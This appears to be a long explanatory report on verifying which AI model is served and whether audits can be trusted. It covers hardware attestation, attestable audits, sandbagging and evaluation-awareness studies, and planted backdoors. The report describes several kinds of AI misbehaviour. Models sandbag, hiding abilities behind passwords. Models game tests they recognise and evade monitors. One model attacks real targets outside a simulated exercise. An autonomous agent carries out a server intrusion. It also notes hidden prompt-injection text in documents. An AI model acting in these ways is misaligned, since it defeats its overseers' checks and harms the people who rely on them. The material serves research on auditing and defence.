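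Chip makers reply that they never promised to prevent physical attacks. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel and AMD consider such attacks out of scope, and NVIDIA's documentation excludes them. The makers designed these server products for data centres whose operators provide the physical security. That limit is reasonable for a product meant to protect a company from its cloud provider's software and remote staff. But many services, particularly in cryptocurrency, use the chips to avoid trusting the operator, and some marketing encourages this. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a page in a security guide, repeats a company's claim that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". Intel has also indicated that it can't fix the underlying weakness in current processors with an update.

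The obvious remedy is better physical security, such as housing the machines with a company that has no stake in the result and controls and records who enters. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite an earlier RAND report, which says that protecting model weights from the most capable attackers requires TEEs with protections against physical attack. Tamper-evident seals and enclosures could also show that someone had opened a server, but they only help if an independent inspector checks them, and by then an extracted key may already be in use elsewhere.

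Verifiers can also accept reports only from machines in known locations. Chuang and colleagues describe services that now check whether the hardware is in a secure cloud data centre, and a stricter option in which users accept only listed processors. Apple's ledger of Google hardware could support a similar check. A key taken from a second-hand server would then be useless because the server isn't on the list, but a key taken from a listed server would still work. The check therefore depends on the security of the buildings that house the listed servers.

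All of these remedies require trusting the people who guard or inspect the machines. A travel company can insist on a neutral cloud provider, but governments that want to check each other's data centres may not agree on a neutral party.

### Proofs that need no trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof of inference would give the travel company evidence that doesn't depend on the chips or the building. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, which fixes them without revealing them, much as a hash would. With each answer, it sends a proof that the committed weights produced this output from this input. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. A provider that used a cheaper model would have almost no chance of producing a valid proof, even on its own machines.

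This is possible because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 grids of numbers, A and B, takes about 69 billion multiplications by the ordinary method. To check a claimed answer C, a verifier can choose a random column of numbers r and test whether A(Br) = Cr, which takes only about 50 million. If C is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. Proof systems use related shortcuts and add cryptography so that the verifier doesn't need to see A and B.

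The provider's side of the work is the hard part, because the provider has to translate all of the model's arithmetic into a form it can prove. Ansari cites working demonstrations for small models but estimates that the extra time and computation for the largest ones are orders of magnitude beyond what is commercially viable. No provider in the survey offers such proofs, and Ansari's rating implies that they are roughly five to ten years away. By comparison, a well-configured TEE adds 1–3% overhead.

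Homomorphic encryption, which lets a provider run a model on data it can't read, is also slow. *OpenPcc* cites a GPU system that produces about 0.2 tokens a second, so a 500-token answer would take more than 40 minutes. The encryption hides the customer's data but, as Chrapek and colleagues point out, doesn't prove that the provider did the right calculation.

Researchers are trying to reduce the computation that proofs require by proving only selected parts of a calculation or by combining proofs with TEEs. A provider could also commit to all its answers, and the verifier could then request proofs for a random sample. If the provider had substituted 5% of the answers, a random sample of 59 would include at least one substitute about 95% of the time. Unlike the statistical tests on text, this method would produce no false positives if an honest provider could reproduce each answer exactly.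 Exact reproduction is difficult because GPUs round results slightly differently from run to run, while proofs generally need exact whole-number arithmetic. The provider would probably have to serve a version of the model built for proving.

Zero-knowledge proofs don't hide the customer's data from the provider, which needs the prompt to run the model. A hospital that wants to verify the model and keep its records private from the provider would still need a TEE or something like homomorphic encryption.

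## Tying a safety audit to the model in use

An attested hash can show the travel company that its provider is running the same weights as last week, but not whether anyone has tested them. Even a published test result may not apply to those weights, because the developer could have given the tester a different version from the one customers use.

### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

LMArena is a website where people type in a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes give each model a rating on the Elo scale, which is also used in chess. On 5 April 2025, Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick. Its launch post, which Willison (2025) reproduces, reported an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", enough for second place. People who downloaded Maverick got a different version.

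LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The experimental version tended to write longer answers with more formatting and a lot of emoticons, The Decoder (2025) reported. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena ranked the downloadable version below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A user found it in 32nd place, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

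Meta said that it experiments with many versions and had tuned this one for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena's rules didn't expressly forbid customised models, and that Meta's submission had "Experimental" in its name. But Meta hadn't told readers that the score didn't apply to the model they could download. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

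LMArena measures popularity, but a developer could do the same with a safety test by submitting a version that refuses more requests. LMArena could rank the public Maverick separately because Meta had published the weights. With a closed model, outsiders have only an API that the developer controls. Arena, as the site is now called, requires developers to confirm in writing that a pre-release model is identical to the one they intend to release, and removes the model from the ranking if it differs. This rule encourages developers to be honest but doesn't give Arena a way to check that the two models are identical.

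### From a sealed test to a signed answer

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose replacing such a promise with a signed measurement. Their protocol also addresses mistrust between developers and auditors. A developer doesn't want to hand over its weights, which might leak, and an auditor doesn't want to hand over its test questions, which the developer might use for training. The protocol combines the weights and questions inside a TEE, where neither party can see the other's secrets.

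The auditor and a regulator first agree on the test code and questions. A machine then starts a TEE from a published software image, and the developer and the auditor each check its attestation. The developer encrypts the weights with the TEE's public key and uploads them. The auditor does the same with the test code and questions.

The test runs in a sandbox, a compartment that stops code in either upload from tampering with the rest of the TEE. It returns a single overall result, which leaves little room for smuggling out the weights. The hardware signs a statement that links the result to a hash of the model and a hash of the test. The statement goes into a public log, and the TEE shuts down. (In the paper's pseudocode, the signing step covers the two hashes but omits the result, although the text says that it covers all three. A real implementation would have to include the result, or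 someone could attach a better score to a genuine signature.)

When a customer later uses the model, a new TEE fetches the audit statement from the log. The developer loads the weights, and the TEE hashes them and shuts down if the hash doesn't match the audited model's. The customer sends an encrypted question and receives the answer with another signed statement, which covers the model's hash, the question, the answer and the audit result. If the answer is harmful, the customer can show this statement to the regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

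Under this protocol, nobody could have passed off the experimental Maverick's score as the public version's, because the two have different hashes. Customers would still have to trust the hardware maker, and a developer that owns the machine may be able to forge the statements. Developers could repeat the audit on several makers' hardware and let customers choose which to trust, but Schnabl and colleagues warn that a break in any one of those systems would expose the weights and the questions.

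### The cost of the prototype

The prototype runs on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of a TEE, without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has eight billion weights, and compressed it to 4 bits per weight to save memory. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions, XSum contains news articles to summarise, and ToxicChat contains messages from real users, including attempts to get past a model's refusals. For comparison, they also ran the compressed model on the same number of processor cores without the enclave, and a 16-bit version on an ordinary GPU.

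| | Enclave | Processor only | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers, ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Similarity to reference summaries, XSum | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

The enclave made little difference to the scores. The gap on MMLU was 1.2 percentage points, or six questions in 500, which Schnabl and colleagues attribute to randomness in how the model picks tokens. But each token costs about 48 times as much in the enclave as on the GPU. (The paper's headline figure of 21.7 is for the processor without the enclave.) Most of the extra cost comes from doing without a GPU. The enclave itself reduced the speed by only about 10%, but it needed a larger machine, which doubled the hourly price. A 500-token answer would take four and a half minutes,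 so this hardware might suit an occasional audit but not serving customers. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version with protected GPUs to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

Compressing the model also weakens the evidence. The protocol has an optional step in which a TEE compresses a model and signs the hashes of both versions, so that a developer can have the small version audited and serve the full one. The signed statement proves that the small version came from the full one, but not that they behave alike. On MMLU, the full model scored 7.5 points higher than the audited one, though part of that gap came from a difference in how much text the two set-ups could handle at once. In a separate comparison, versions compressed to 2, 4 and 8 bits gave 10, 12 and 11 toxic answers in 500. These similar counts are mildly reassuring, but they are too small to show that compression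 has no effect.

### Attesting how a model was made

An audit of the finished model can't show which data went into it. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends attestation to the steps that produce a model, including dataset preparation, training, fine-tuning and compression, as well as to testing and chat sessions. For each step, the hardware signs hashes of the inputs and outputs. A verifier can link these signed statements into a chain. If the fine-tuned model has the same hash as the model that answered a question, the verifier can trace the answer back to the fine-tuning data.

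Large datasets make this difficult because they often don't fit in protected memory. The training program then reads records from an ordinary disk in random order, and whoever controls the disk could replace some of them after the TEE has hashed the file. Chantasantitam and colleagues therefore hash each record as the program reads it and multiply the hashes modulo a large prime, which gives the same result in any order. Suppose three records have hashes of 3, 5 and 7, and the prime is 101. The product is 105, which leaves a remainder of 4. If someone replaces the last record with one whose hash is 8, the remainder becomes 19. Each hash also covers the record's position in the dataset, so swapping two records changes the result too. The method works only if the program reads every record exactly once.

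Chantasantitam and colleagues tested their system on an Intel processor with TDX and an Nvidia H100. With the data on disk, training GPT-2, a small model from 2019, took 425 minutes with attestation instead of 401 without it. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B took 262 minutes instead of 258, and testing it on MMLU took 8.8 minutes instead of 7.8. Answering a single prompt took 43 seconds instead of 15, mainly because the system had to hash the whole model. A session of 50 prompts needed only one hash and took 256 seconds instead of 227. The abstract reports an overhead below 11% for common operations, but for this session it was 11.4% of the total time. The comparison runs also used TDX, so none of these figures includes the time that TDX itself adds.

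The system doesn't cover side channels (leaks through timing or power use), physical attacks or attempts to make the service unavailable. Chantasantitam and colleagues also leave training across many machines to future work, which rules out the largest models for now. Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion weights, according to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026). Even at 4 bits each, those weights would take up 200 GB, more than twice the memory of the prototype's GPU.

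As with the weights, the hash of a dataset is useful only if someone the verifier trusts has examined the dataset and published its hash. The system can also attest to statistics about a confidential dataset, such as how often each word occurs, without revealing the records.

### Appealing a grant decision

A public body could use the same methods to answer complaints about its own AI system. Suppose a research funding agency has a language model score proposals before a human panel decides. The agency keeps its scoring rubric secret so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to it. But a rejected applicant may suspect that the agency changed the rubric after the deadline, or that someone lowered the score by hand. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes a system for this situation, but only as a design, with no prototype or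 cost figures.

When the agency adopts its policy, it publishes a signed list of hashes for the approved model, rubric, prompt template and software. When a proposal arrives, a program hashes the original file and removes any content invisible to a human reader, such as white text on a white background. An applicant could use such text to hide an instruction to award the highest score. The program also hashes the cleaned version and records anything suspicious. A TEE then loads the model and the rubric, and an outside verifier checks the TEE's measurement against the published list. The model scores the cleaned proposal, and the TEE signs a bundle containing the scores, the time, the measurement and the hashes of both versions of the proposal. The panel receives the bundle and makes the decision.

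If the applicant appeals, an independent auditor can confirm that the agency evaluated the right file with the declared rubric and that nobody altered the scores afterwards. The applicant doesn't need to see the rubric. The weak point is the cleaning program, which runs outside the TEE. If it deleted a paragraph of the proposal, the auditor couldn't tell from the changed hash, because harmless cleaning changes the hash too. The auditor would have to run the approved cleaning program on the original file and compare the output with the file the agency evaluated.

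The agency also has a conflict of interest if it maintains the list of approved hashes, so Bicakci suggests giving that job to an independent body. Even then, if the rubric favours well-known universities, the system will produce valid attestations of biased scores.

### How much a signed score proves

A safety audit has the same limitation, since the hardware can sign a score even if the test is poor. The prototype's ToxicChat run found 12 toxic answers in 500, which is consistent with a true rate between about 1.4% and 4.1%. A small classifier model labelled the toxic answers, so its mistakes also affect the result. MMLU mostly measures knowledge, so a high score doesn't show that a model would refuse to help with a cyberattack. If the questions are secret, customers can't judge the test themselves and depend on the regulator that approved it.

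A developer could also run the audit many times and publish only the best result. Suppose it submits 20 variants of equal ability, and chance gives their scores a standard deviation of two points. The best of the 20 will on average score nearly four points above their true level, and its signature will still be genuine. An auditor could prevent this by requiring developers to register every run in the public log before it starts, so that anyone could see that 19 results were missing. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest a related precaution for individual answers, in which the verifier publishes nonces that expire. This makes it harder for a provider to repeat a prompt until it gets an answer it likes.

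### One audited week in 52

Suppose a provider has its model audited every January and updates the weights every Monday. The audited version would be in use for one week in 52. In the other 51, the hash of the new weights wouldn't match that of the audited version, so a TEE that follows the protocol would refuse to load them. The provider would have to keep serving the January version, have each update examined, or agree with the auditor on how much change is acceptable.

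Some customers, such as hospitals, might prefer a model that stays the same, and the provider could offer them the January version alongside the latest one. But customers who stayed on the January version would miss the fix for any fault discovered in February.

Re-examining every update is affordable if the audit is an automated benchmark. A test that uses a million tokens would cost $58 on the prototype, or about $3,000 for a year of weekly runs, though a larger model would cost more. The developer would also learn from the weekly scores which changes raise its score on the secret questions, so the auditor would have to keep replacing the questions. Experts who spend weeks probing a model by hand can't repeat their audit for every weekly update.

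The limit on how much a model can change after an audit has to be set by its behaviour, not by how many weights changed. The auditor could accept any update that lowers the model's test score by no more than two points. But if each test consists of 500 new questions and the model gets about half of them right, an update that leaves its ability unchanged will fail about a quarter of the time. With 10,000 questions per test, it will fail about 0.2% of the time.

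The auditor should also compare each update with the January version. If it compares each update only with the previous week's, a model that loses half a point every week will pass every time and end the year 25 points worse. With attested fine-tuning, the auditor could also require that each update came from the audited weights, used training data that the auditor had examined, and passed a short test. The short test might still miss a new fault.

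### The parts around the model

Even in the week after the audit, customers use more than the audited weights. A deployed system usually includes a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), tools such as web search, and filters that block some requests or answers. Some systems also have a router that chooses between several models. In the prototype's MMLU test, the system prompt described the model as a knowledgeable assistant, and the instructions in the user's message were to reply with one letter. A travel company would give the same model different instructions and the ability to spend a customer's money.

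An audit that tests the model without the service's filters may make the service look more dangerous than it is, and one that tests the whole service may make it look too safe if the provider later turns the filters off. A router could also send some questions to a cheaper model that nobody has audited. Under the Attestable Audits protocol, a customer could detect this by checking the statement attached to every answer, but checking only once at the start of the session might not be enough.

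Tools are harder for an audit to cover. An auditor can measure the software that runs a web search, but not the pages it will return next month, and one of those pages may contain instructions that hijack the agent. Memory causes a similar problem. Schnabl and colleagues give each session a fresh TEE with no lasting storage, so a travel assistant built this way couldn't remember between sessions that a customer prefers aisle seats. If it stored that preference elsewhere, the stored data would be another input that the audit hadn't covered.

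Bicakci's design measures the model, the prompt template and the software, and an auditor could add filters and routing rules. But the more parts a measurement covers, the more often it changes. If one hash covers everything, any edit to the system prompt invalidates the audit. Separate hashes would show which part had changed, and the auditor could set a different rule for each. For example, new weights might require the full audit, while a change to a filter might require only the tests of harmful requests.

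## Inspecting a model that may behave differently under test

An audit can cover the right weights, prompt and filters and still mislead customers if the model behaves well only while being examined. Car regulators faced this problem in September 2015, when the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of programming its diesel cars to run their full emissions controls only during tests.

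### Volkswagen's diesel cars and the road test

The official test took place in a laboratory, where the car's wheels turned on rollers and the driver followed a published schedule of speeds. The car's software could detect the test from signs such as a steering wheel that hardly moved. It kept nitrogen oxide emissions within the legal limit during the test and let them rise on the road. Repeating the laboratory test would have produced the same good result.

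John German of the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, expected American diesels to be relatively clean because US limits were stricter, and he hoped to use them as an example for Europe. Researchers at West Virginia University fitted cars with portable instruments, measured the exhaust while driving, and found nitrogen oxides at up to 35 times the US limit. The measurements showed that the cars polluted more on the road than in the laboratory, but not why. Some other makers' cars also polluted more on the road without any cheating software. Volkswagen admitted what its software did only after regulators had pressed it for an explanation for more than a year.

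The Volkswagen case suggests that a test an AI model can recognise may be worthless, and that measuring the model in ordinary use can expose a difference in behaviour before anyone understands it. In other respects, cars are easier to inspect. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the rule that recognised the test, and an expert who obtained the code could read it. A model may learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it, and nobody can read its weights like a program. A diesel engine also emits nitrogen oxides the whole time it runs, so a few drives provide plenty of data. A model's most serious faults may appear in only one task in thousands, and people may disagree about whether they are faults at all.

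### Looking for planted faults

Nobody can measure how often inspectors miss real hidden faults, because nobody knows where those faults are. Researchers therefore plant faults in models and ask other people to find them. In March 2025, Anthropic ran one of these "auditing games" with a model trained to exploit flaws in the automated scoring used in its training, and to keep quiet about it. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what it had learned. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) counts three of the four as successful. The fourth team failed. It had only black-box access and, unlike the others, couldn't search the training data, so the result doesn't show how much access to the weights helped by itself.

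Every team in that game knew there was something to find. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) also included models that were not sandbagging. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test, and it matters because developers test models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, to decide which safeguards they need.

In this game, which the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) ran with two partners, a red team prepared five models. Two of them underperformed on at least one test unless the input contained a password. The password had to raise the score by at least 10 percentage points, which let the researchers confirm that the ability was still there. The other three models were benign, though two had harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team of three or four people had to work out which models were sandbagging, using the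 weights, the test transcripts and a small trusted model for comparison. The team spent up to 160 person-hours on a first phase without retraining the models, and up to 80 on a second phase in which it could retrain them.

| Model | What it was | Suspicion, phase one | Suspicion, phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | underperformed on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | underperformed on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
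| Baobab | benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | benign | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Coin tosses would have got two and a half right on average. After the first phase, the team wrote, "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The team's suspicion percentages are probably exaggerated, because to win it had to assign at least 90% to every guilty model.

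Reading transcripts didn't expose Cedar, because its wrong answers looked like the honest mistakes of a weaker model. It also led the blue team to suspect innocent models. Yew was a copy of the team's own trusted model, padded with layers that did nothing. The team expected a model of that size to be more capable and thought it was hiding its ability when it failed. Trying different prompts was no more reliable, because even apparently irrelevant prompts sometimes raised a benign model's score. In an easier trial game, the blue team had caught one of two sandbagging models and accused no innocent ones, so the success of an inspection depends a lot on how hard somebody has tried to fool the inspectors.

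AuditBench is much larger. Sheshadri and colleagues took 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and planted each in four models using different training methods. They trained all 56 models not to confess. The investigator, an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

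With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool raised that to 58.0%. The tool used a second AI model to write many varied openings, had the suspect model continue them as plain text instead of answering a user, and returned all the results to the agent. This still counts as black-box access, but it requires control over the raw input, which an ordinary chat window doesn't offer.

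Results varied widely with how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged across tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest of the four groups and 22.2% for the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Tools for looking inside the models raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in the easiest group and lowered it slightly in the hardest. This is weak evidence against white-box access, because the agent often failed to use the clues it received. For example, one tool correctly pointed to features of programming problems in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The tools helped more in other cases. Using chat alone, the agent exposed one model's bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs, compared with 8 of 16 when it had a tool that breaks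 the model's internal activity into recognisable topics.

These success rates may overstate the inspectors' ability, because ten guesses is generous and every model had a planted fault. Without fault-free models, the benchmark can't measure how often an agent would report a fault where there is none. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that a fault planted by brief training may be easier to find than one that develops gradually.

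### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

In these games, researchers trained the faults directly into the models. A model may also change its behaviour because it detects that it is being tested, as Volkswagen's software did. Researchers therefore measure evaluation awareness in three main ways, whose results don't always agree.

Inspectors can ask a model whether a transcript came from a test or from real use. Needham and colleagues put this question to nine leading models, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best result was an AUROC of 0.83, which means that if you pick one transcript of each kind at random, the model rates the test as more test-like 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. For transcripts of agents at work, the best score was 0.95. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which builds on this study, found that the wording of the question and the choice of model that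 generated the transcripts both affect the scores noticeably.

Researchers can also read the model's chain of thought, the text that many models write while working towards an answer, and count how often it mentions a test. The remaining method is to examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes an input. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a linear probe, a simple formula, on the activations of six models. The probe could separate test prompts from real ones in all six, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer.

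A model may recognise tests more often while mentioning them less. The UK AI Security Institute compared two versions of Anthropic's Claude, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). When asked after the interaction, Opus 4.5 identified the test 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. But the rate of unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. An inspector who read only the transcripts would have concluded that Opus 4.6 recognised tests less often than Opus 4.5.

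In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that spoken awareness of being tested had risen from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. Developers' reports for 2026 suggest that the problem persists. In May, Anthropic noted "some concerning hints" about it in Claude Opus 4.8. In June, Anthropic described the rates of awareness in Claude Mythos 5 as significant and said the awareness was "not always verbalized". Anthropic also reported significantly more spoken awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models.

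OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo tested Astra for strategic deception and sabotage over three days. Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At the highest effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

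### Recognising a test and acting on it

A model that recognises a test may still behave exactly as it would in use. OpenAI therefore counts reasoning about how a grader or monitor will judge the model separately from "oversight gaming", which is behaviour that appears to follow from such reasoning and makes the test result misleading. Another AI model classifies the cases by reading the chain of thought. OpenAI acknowledges that this classification doesn't establish that the reasoning caused the behaviour, since it rests on an interpretation of the text.

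Better evidence comes from changing the awareness and watching the behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites the September 2025 work with Apollo, in which inserting or removing reasoning about tests in the chain of thought changed how often models took covert actions. Researchers can also intervene on the activations directly, with a method called steering. They find a direction v that seems to correspond to "this is a test" and add some multiple λ of it to the activations h:

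h′ = h + λv

A negative λ should make the model less likely to treat the situation as a test. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's report that suppressing the model's internal recognition of tests modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour.

That would suggest that part of the good behaviour depended on recognising the test, but *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that the direction for "this is a test" may overlap with the one for "refuse this request". Subtracting the test direction would then also remove some of the refusal direction, and the model would misbehave more even if its awareness of the test did not affect its behaviour. The paper also found individual neurons that contribute to both awareness and refusal, so the two effects may be hard to separate.

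Even if a model acts on its awareness of being tested, it may not be hiding anything. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) argues that models may instead be giving researchers what they seem to want. Steering GPT-OSS-20b, a small OpenAI model, towards sycophancy increased its evaluation awareness about as much as steering it towards scheming. Either way, the test misleads the inspector, but a sycophantic model might also act out bad behaviour for a researcher who seems to expect it.

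Recognizing a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked software suppliers outside the exercise. Its reasoning often included the possibility that the environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If Astra attacks only targets that it has correctly identified as fake, the test overstates the danger. However, other companies' models have wrongly described real systems as simulated before exceeding the limits set for them, so an inspector can't simply dismiss such runs.

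### What questions alone can't find

A deliberate fault can be much harder to find than anything in these games. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. To sell approvals, a dishonest company could return a model that is accurate on ordinary applications but approves any with a slight, secret alteration, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested.

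Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the company can make this kind of fault impossible to find by queries alone. Even if the bank could query both the altered model and a clean original as often as it liked, no practical method would find an application on which their answers differed, because finding one would be as hard as forging a digital signature.

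The result concerns a fault planted with a secret key, so it doesn't show that an accidental fault is equally hard to find. The proof covers classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and not language models. It also doesn't show that the fault would stay hidden from someone who examined the weights. In a narrower result, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a planted fault can remain undetectable even to an inspector with the weights and the training data, but only for particular kinds of simple model, and they call this a proof of concept. Nobody has shown the same for large language models.

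The bank may still be able to disable a fault without finding it. It could add a little random noise to each application before the model processes it, which might destroy the secret alteration. This works only if the bank knows roughly how large the alteration can be, and too much noise would make the model useless. Further training on clean data isn't a reliable fix, since the signature-based fault that Goldwasser and colleagues described can survive it. Another option is for the company to prove that it followed the agreed procedure in the original training, including the use of properly generated random numbers at the start. This is hard to arrange when the bank has hired the company for its expertise as well as its computers.

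### What inspectors can still do

An inspector who trusts an earlier copy of a model can run the same inputs through both versions and study the differences. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI agent compared a model's activations from before and after extra training. The agent identified the subject of that training significantly more accurately than methods that only questioned the model. Comparing answers would not expose a fault like the loan company's, but comparing weights would at least show that the model had changed. The method doesn't help if the earlier copy already had the fault. The rules of the sandbagging game barred the blue team from working out which original models the suspects came from, so the team's poor results are little evidence of how well this approach works.

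An inspector can also use a model's activations to check what it says. The blue team trained a linear probe on each model's activations while the model played an honest or a dishonest character, then used the probe to score the model's test answers for deception. Cedar's scores were clearly raised across many tests, but the team didn't trust the probe enough to rely on it. They had good reason for doubt, since Baobab's double negatives set off its probe and Oak's probe didn't work at all. The team had tested Oak's probe by telling Oak to underperform. The deception scores didn't rise, so the team ignored that probe.

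Retraining worked best. In the second phase, the blue team took one correct worked answer from a stronger model and trained a suspect on it repeatedly. Cedar's scores rose sharply on test after test, which raised suspicion of it from 25% to 96%. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking challenges, but when the researchers did so after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

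That rise overstates what Oak had concealed, since the password raised its score by only 13 points. Retraining can also improve benign models. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and the blue team kept it under suspicion. But an inspector who wants to know how dangerous a model could be doesn't have to decide whether it was sandbagging, because the higher score after retraining is the safer basis for choosing safeguards. Taylor and colleagues recommend this training for now, but warn that it may recover hidden ability more easily from a model with a password than from one that learned to sandbag without being trained to. The inspector also needs correct answers to train on and legal or contractual access to the weights.

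The remaining approach is like the road test, which the European Commission made part of the approval of new cars in 2016. OpenAI did something similar when it replayed 54,218 past tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. Astra took over each conversation at the final turn, while another AI model simulated the tools. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

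The replay was realistic but not perfect. An AI judge choosing between the original and Astra's replayed version mistook the replay for the original 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had shown such awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer of the most serious flags recorded. Awareness stated in the reasoning therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though unstated awareness might.

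Monitoring customers' real tasks avoids the artificial setting of a test, and OpenAI now does this whenever Astra uses tools. However, the monitor relies partly on the chain of thought, and OpenAI reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than earlier models. When told to underperform secretly, Astra could evade monitors built to catch such sandbagging. Services that hide requests from their own staff, such as Apple's Private Cloud Compute, would also prevent this kind of monitoring.

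### Presence, absence and several methods together

This evidence may mean that an inspection can show that a model has a fault but never that it has none. In OpenAI's replay, neither model received a flag at the highest level of severity, which OpenAI reserves for misbehaviour that forms part of a broader plan. With no cases in 54,218 tasks, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 18,000 at 95% confidence, and a busy service could handle 18,000 tasks in minutes. This bound also assumes that the monitor misses nothing and that future tasks resemble past ones. OpenAI revised its system card after publication to stress that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability.

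Using several independent methods together may make concealment improbable. Suppose an inspector uses four methods, each of which misses a hidden fault half the time. If their mistakes are independent, all four will miss it only about 6% of the time. However, combining methods also increases false alarms. If each method wrongly flags one clean model in ten, about 34% of clean models will receive at least one false flag.

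The sandbagging game partly supports this reading. Cedar got past the transcript readers and the prompts but not the probe or the retraining. The probe failed on Oak, but the transcripts and prompts had already raised suspicion. AuditBench is less encouraging, because nearly every tool struggled with the same hardest group of models. Agreement between methods may also be weaker evidence than it seems. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the AI models Anthropic uses as evaluators come largely from the same family as the model they judge and may share its assumptions. Methods that rely only on asking questions would all miss a fault like the loan company's.

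The first reading is logically correct, but a regulator deciding whether to admit a model can still act on probabilities. Suppose one model in ten conceals a dangerous ability, and an inspector's combined methods have caught 90% of planted cases in trials and wrongly accused 5% of clean models. A clean result would then reduce the chance of concealment from 10% to about 1.2%. That figure is reliable only if the trials included faults like the one the regulator fears. Existing games can't yet provide these detection and false accusation rates. Taylor and colleagues had ten models and a single blue team, so they decline to estimate detection rates, and AuditBench has no clean models on which to measure false accusations.

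## AI agents that carried no identification: the intrusions of 2026

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, had a long record of what an intruder had done on its servers. Unlike an inspector, who knows whose model is being examined, the company had to work out who had sent the intruder.

### What Hugging Face knew on 16 July

The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days later, describes the intruder's nature much better than its identity. The company had recorded more than 17,000 events across many short-lived machines, and concluded that an autonomous AI system ran the entire attack. The software directing it looked like a framework for security research. But Hugging Face didn't know which model was involved, or even whether it was a jailbroken commercial model or an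 open one. The company named no operator and reported the attack to law enforcement.

The fingerprinting tests that researchers used on resold models wouldn't have helped much, because they need a model that answers the tester's questions, and Hugging Face had only the commands that the intruder left behind. The agents also acted under other people's identities, using access keys that Hugging Face customers had accidentally exposed on the internet and sending many of their requests through outside services.

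When Hugging Face asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack log, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests, because a defender who pastes in attack commands looks much like an attacker. The company instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme for trusted security teams, which depends on knowing who is making a request as well as what it contains.

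### How OpenAI recognised its own agents

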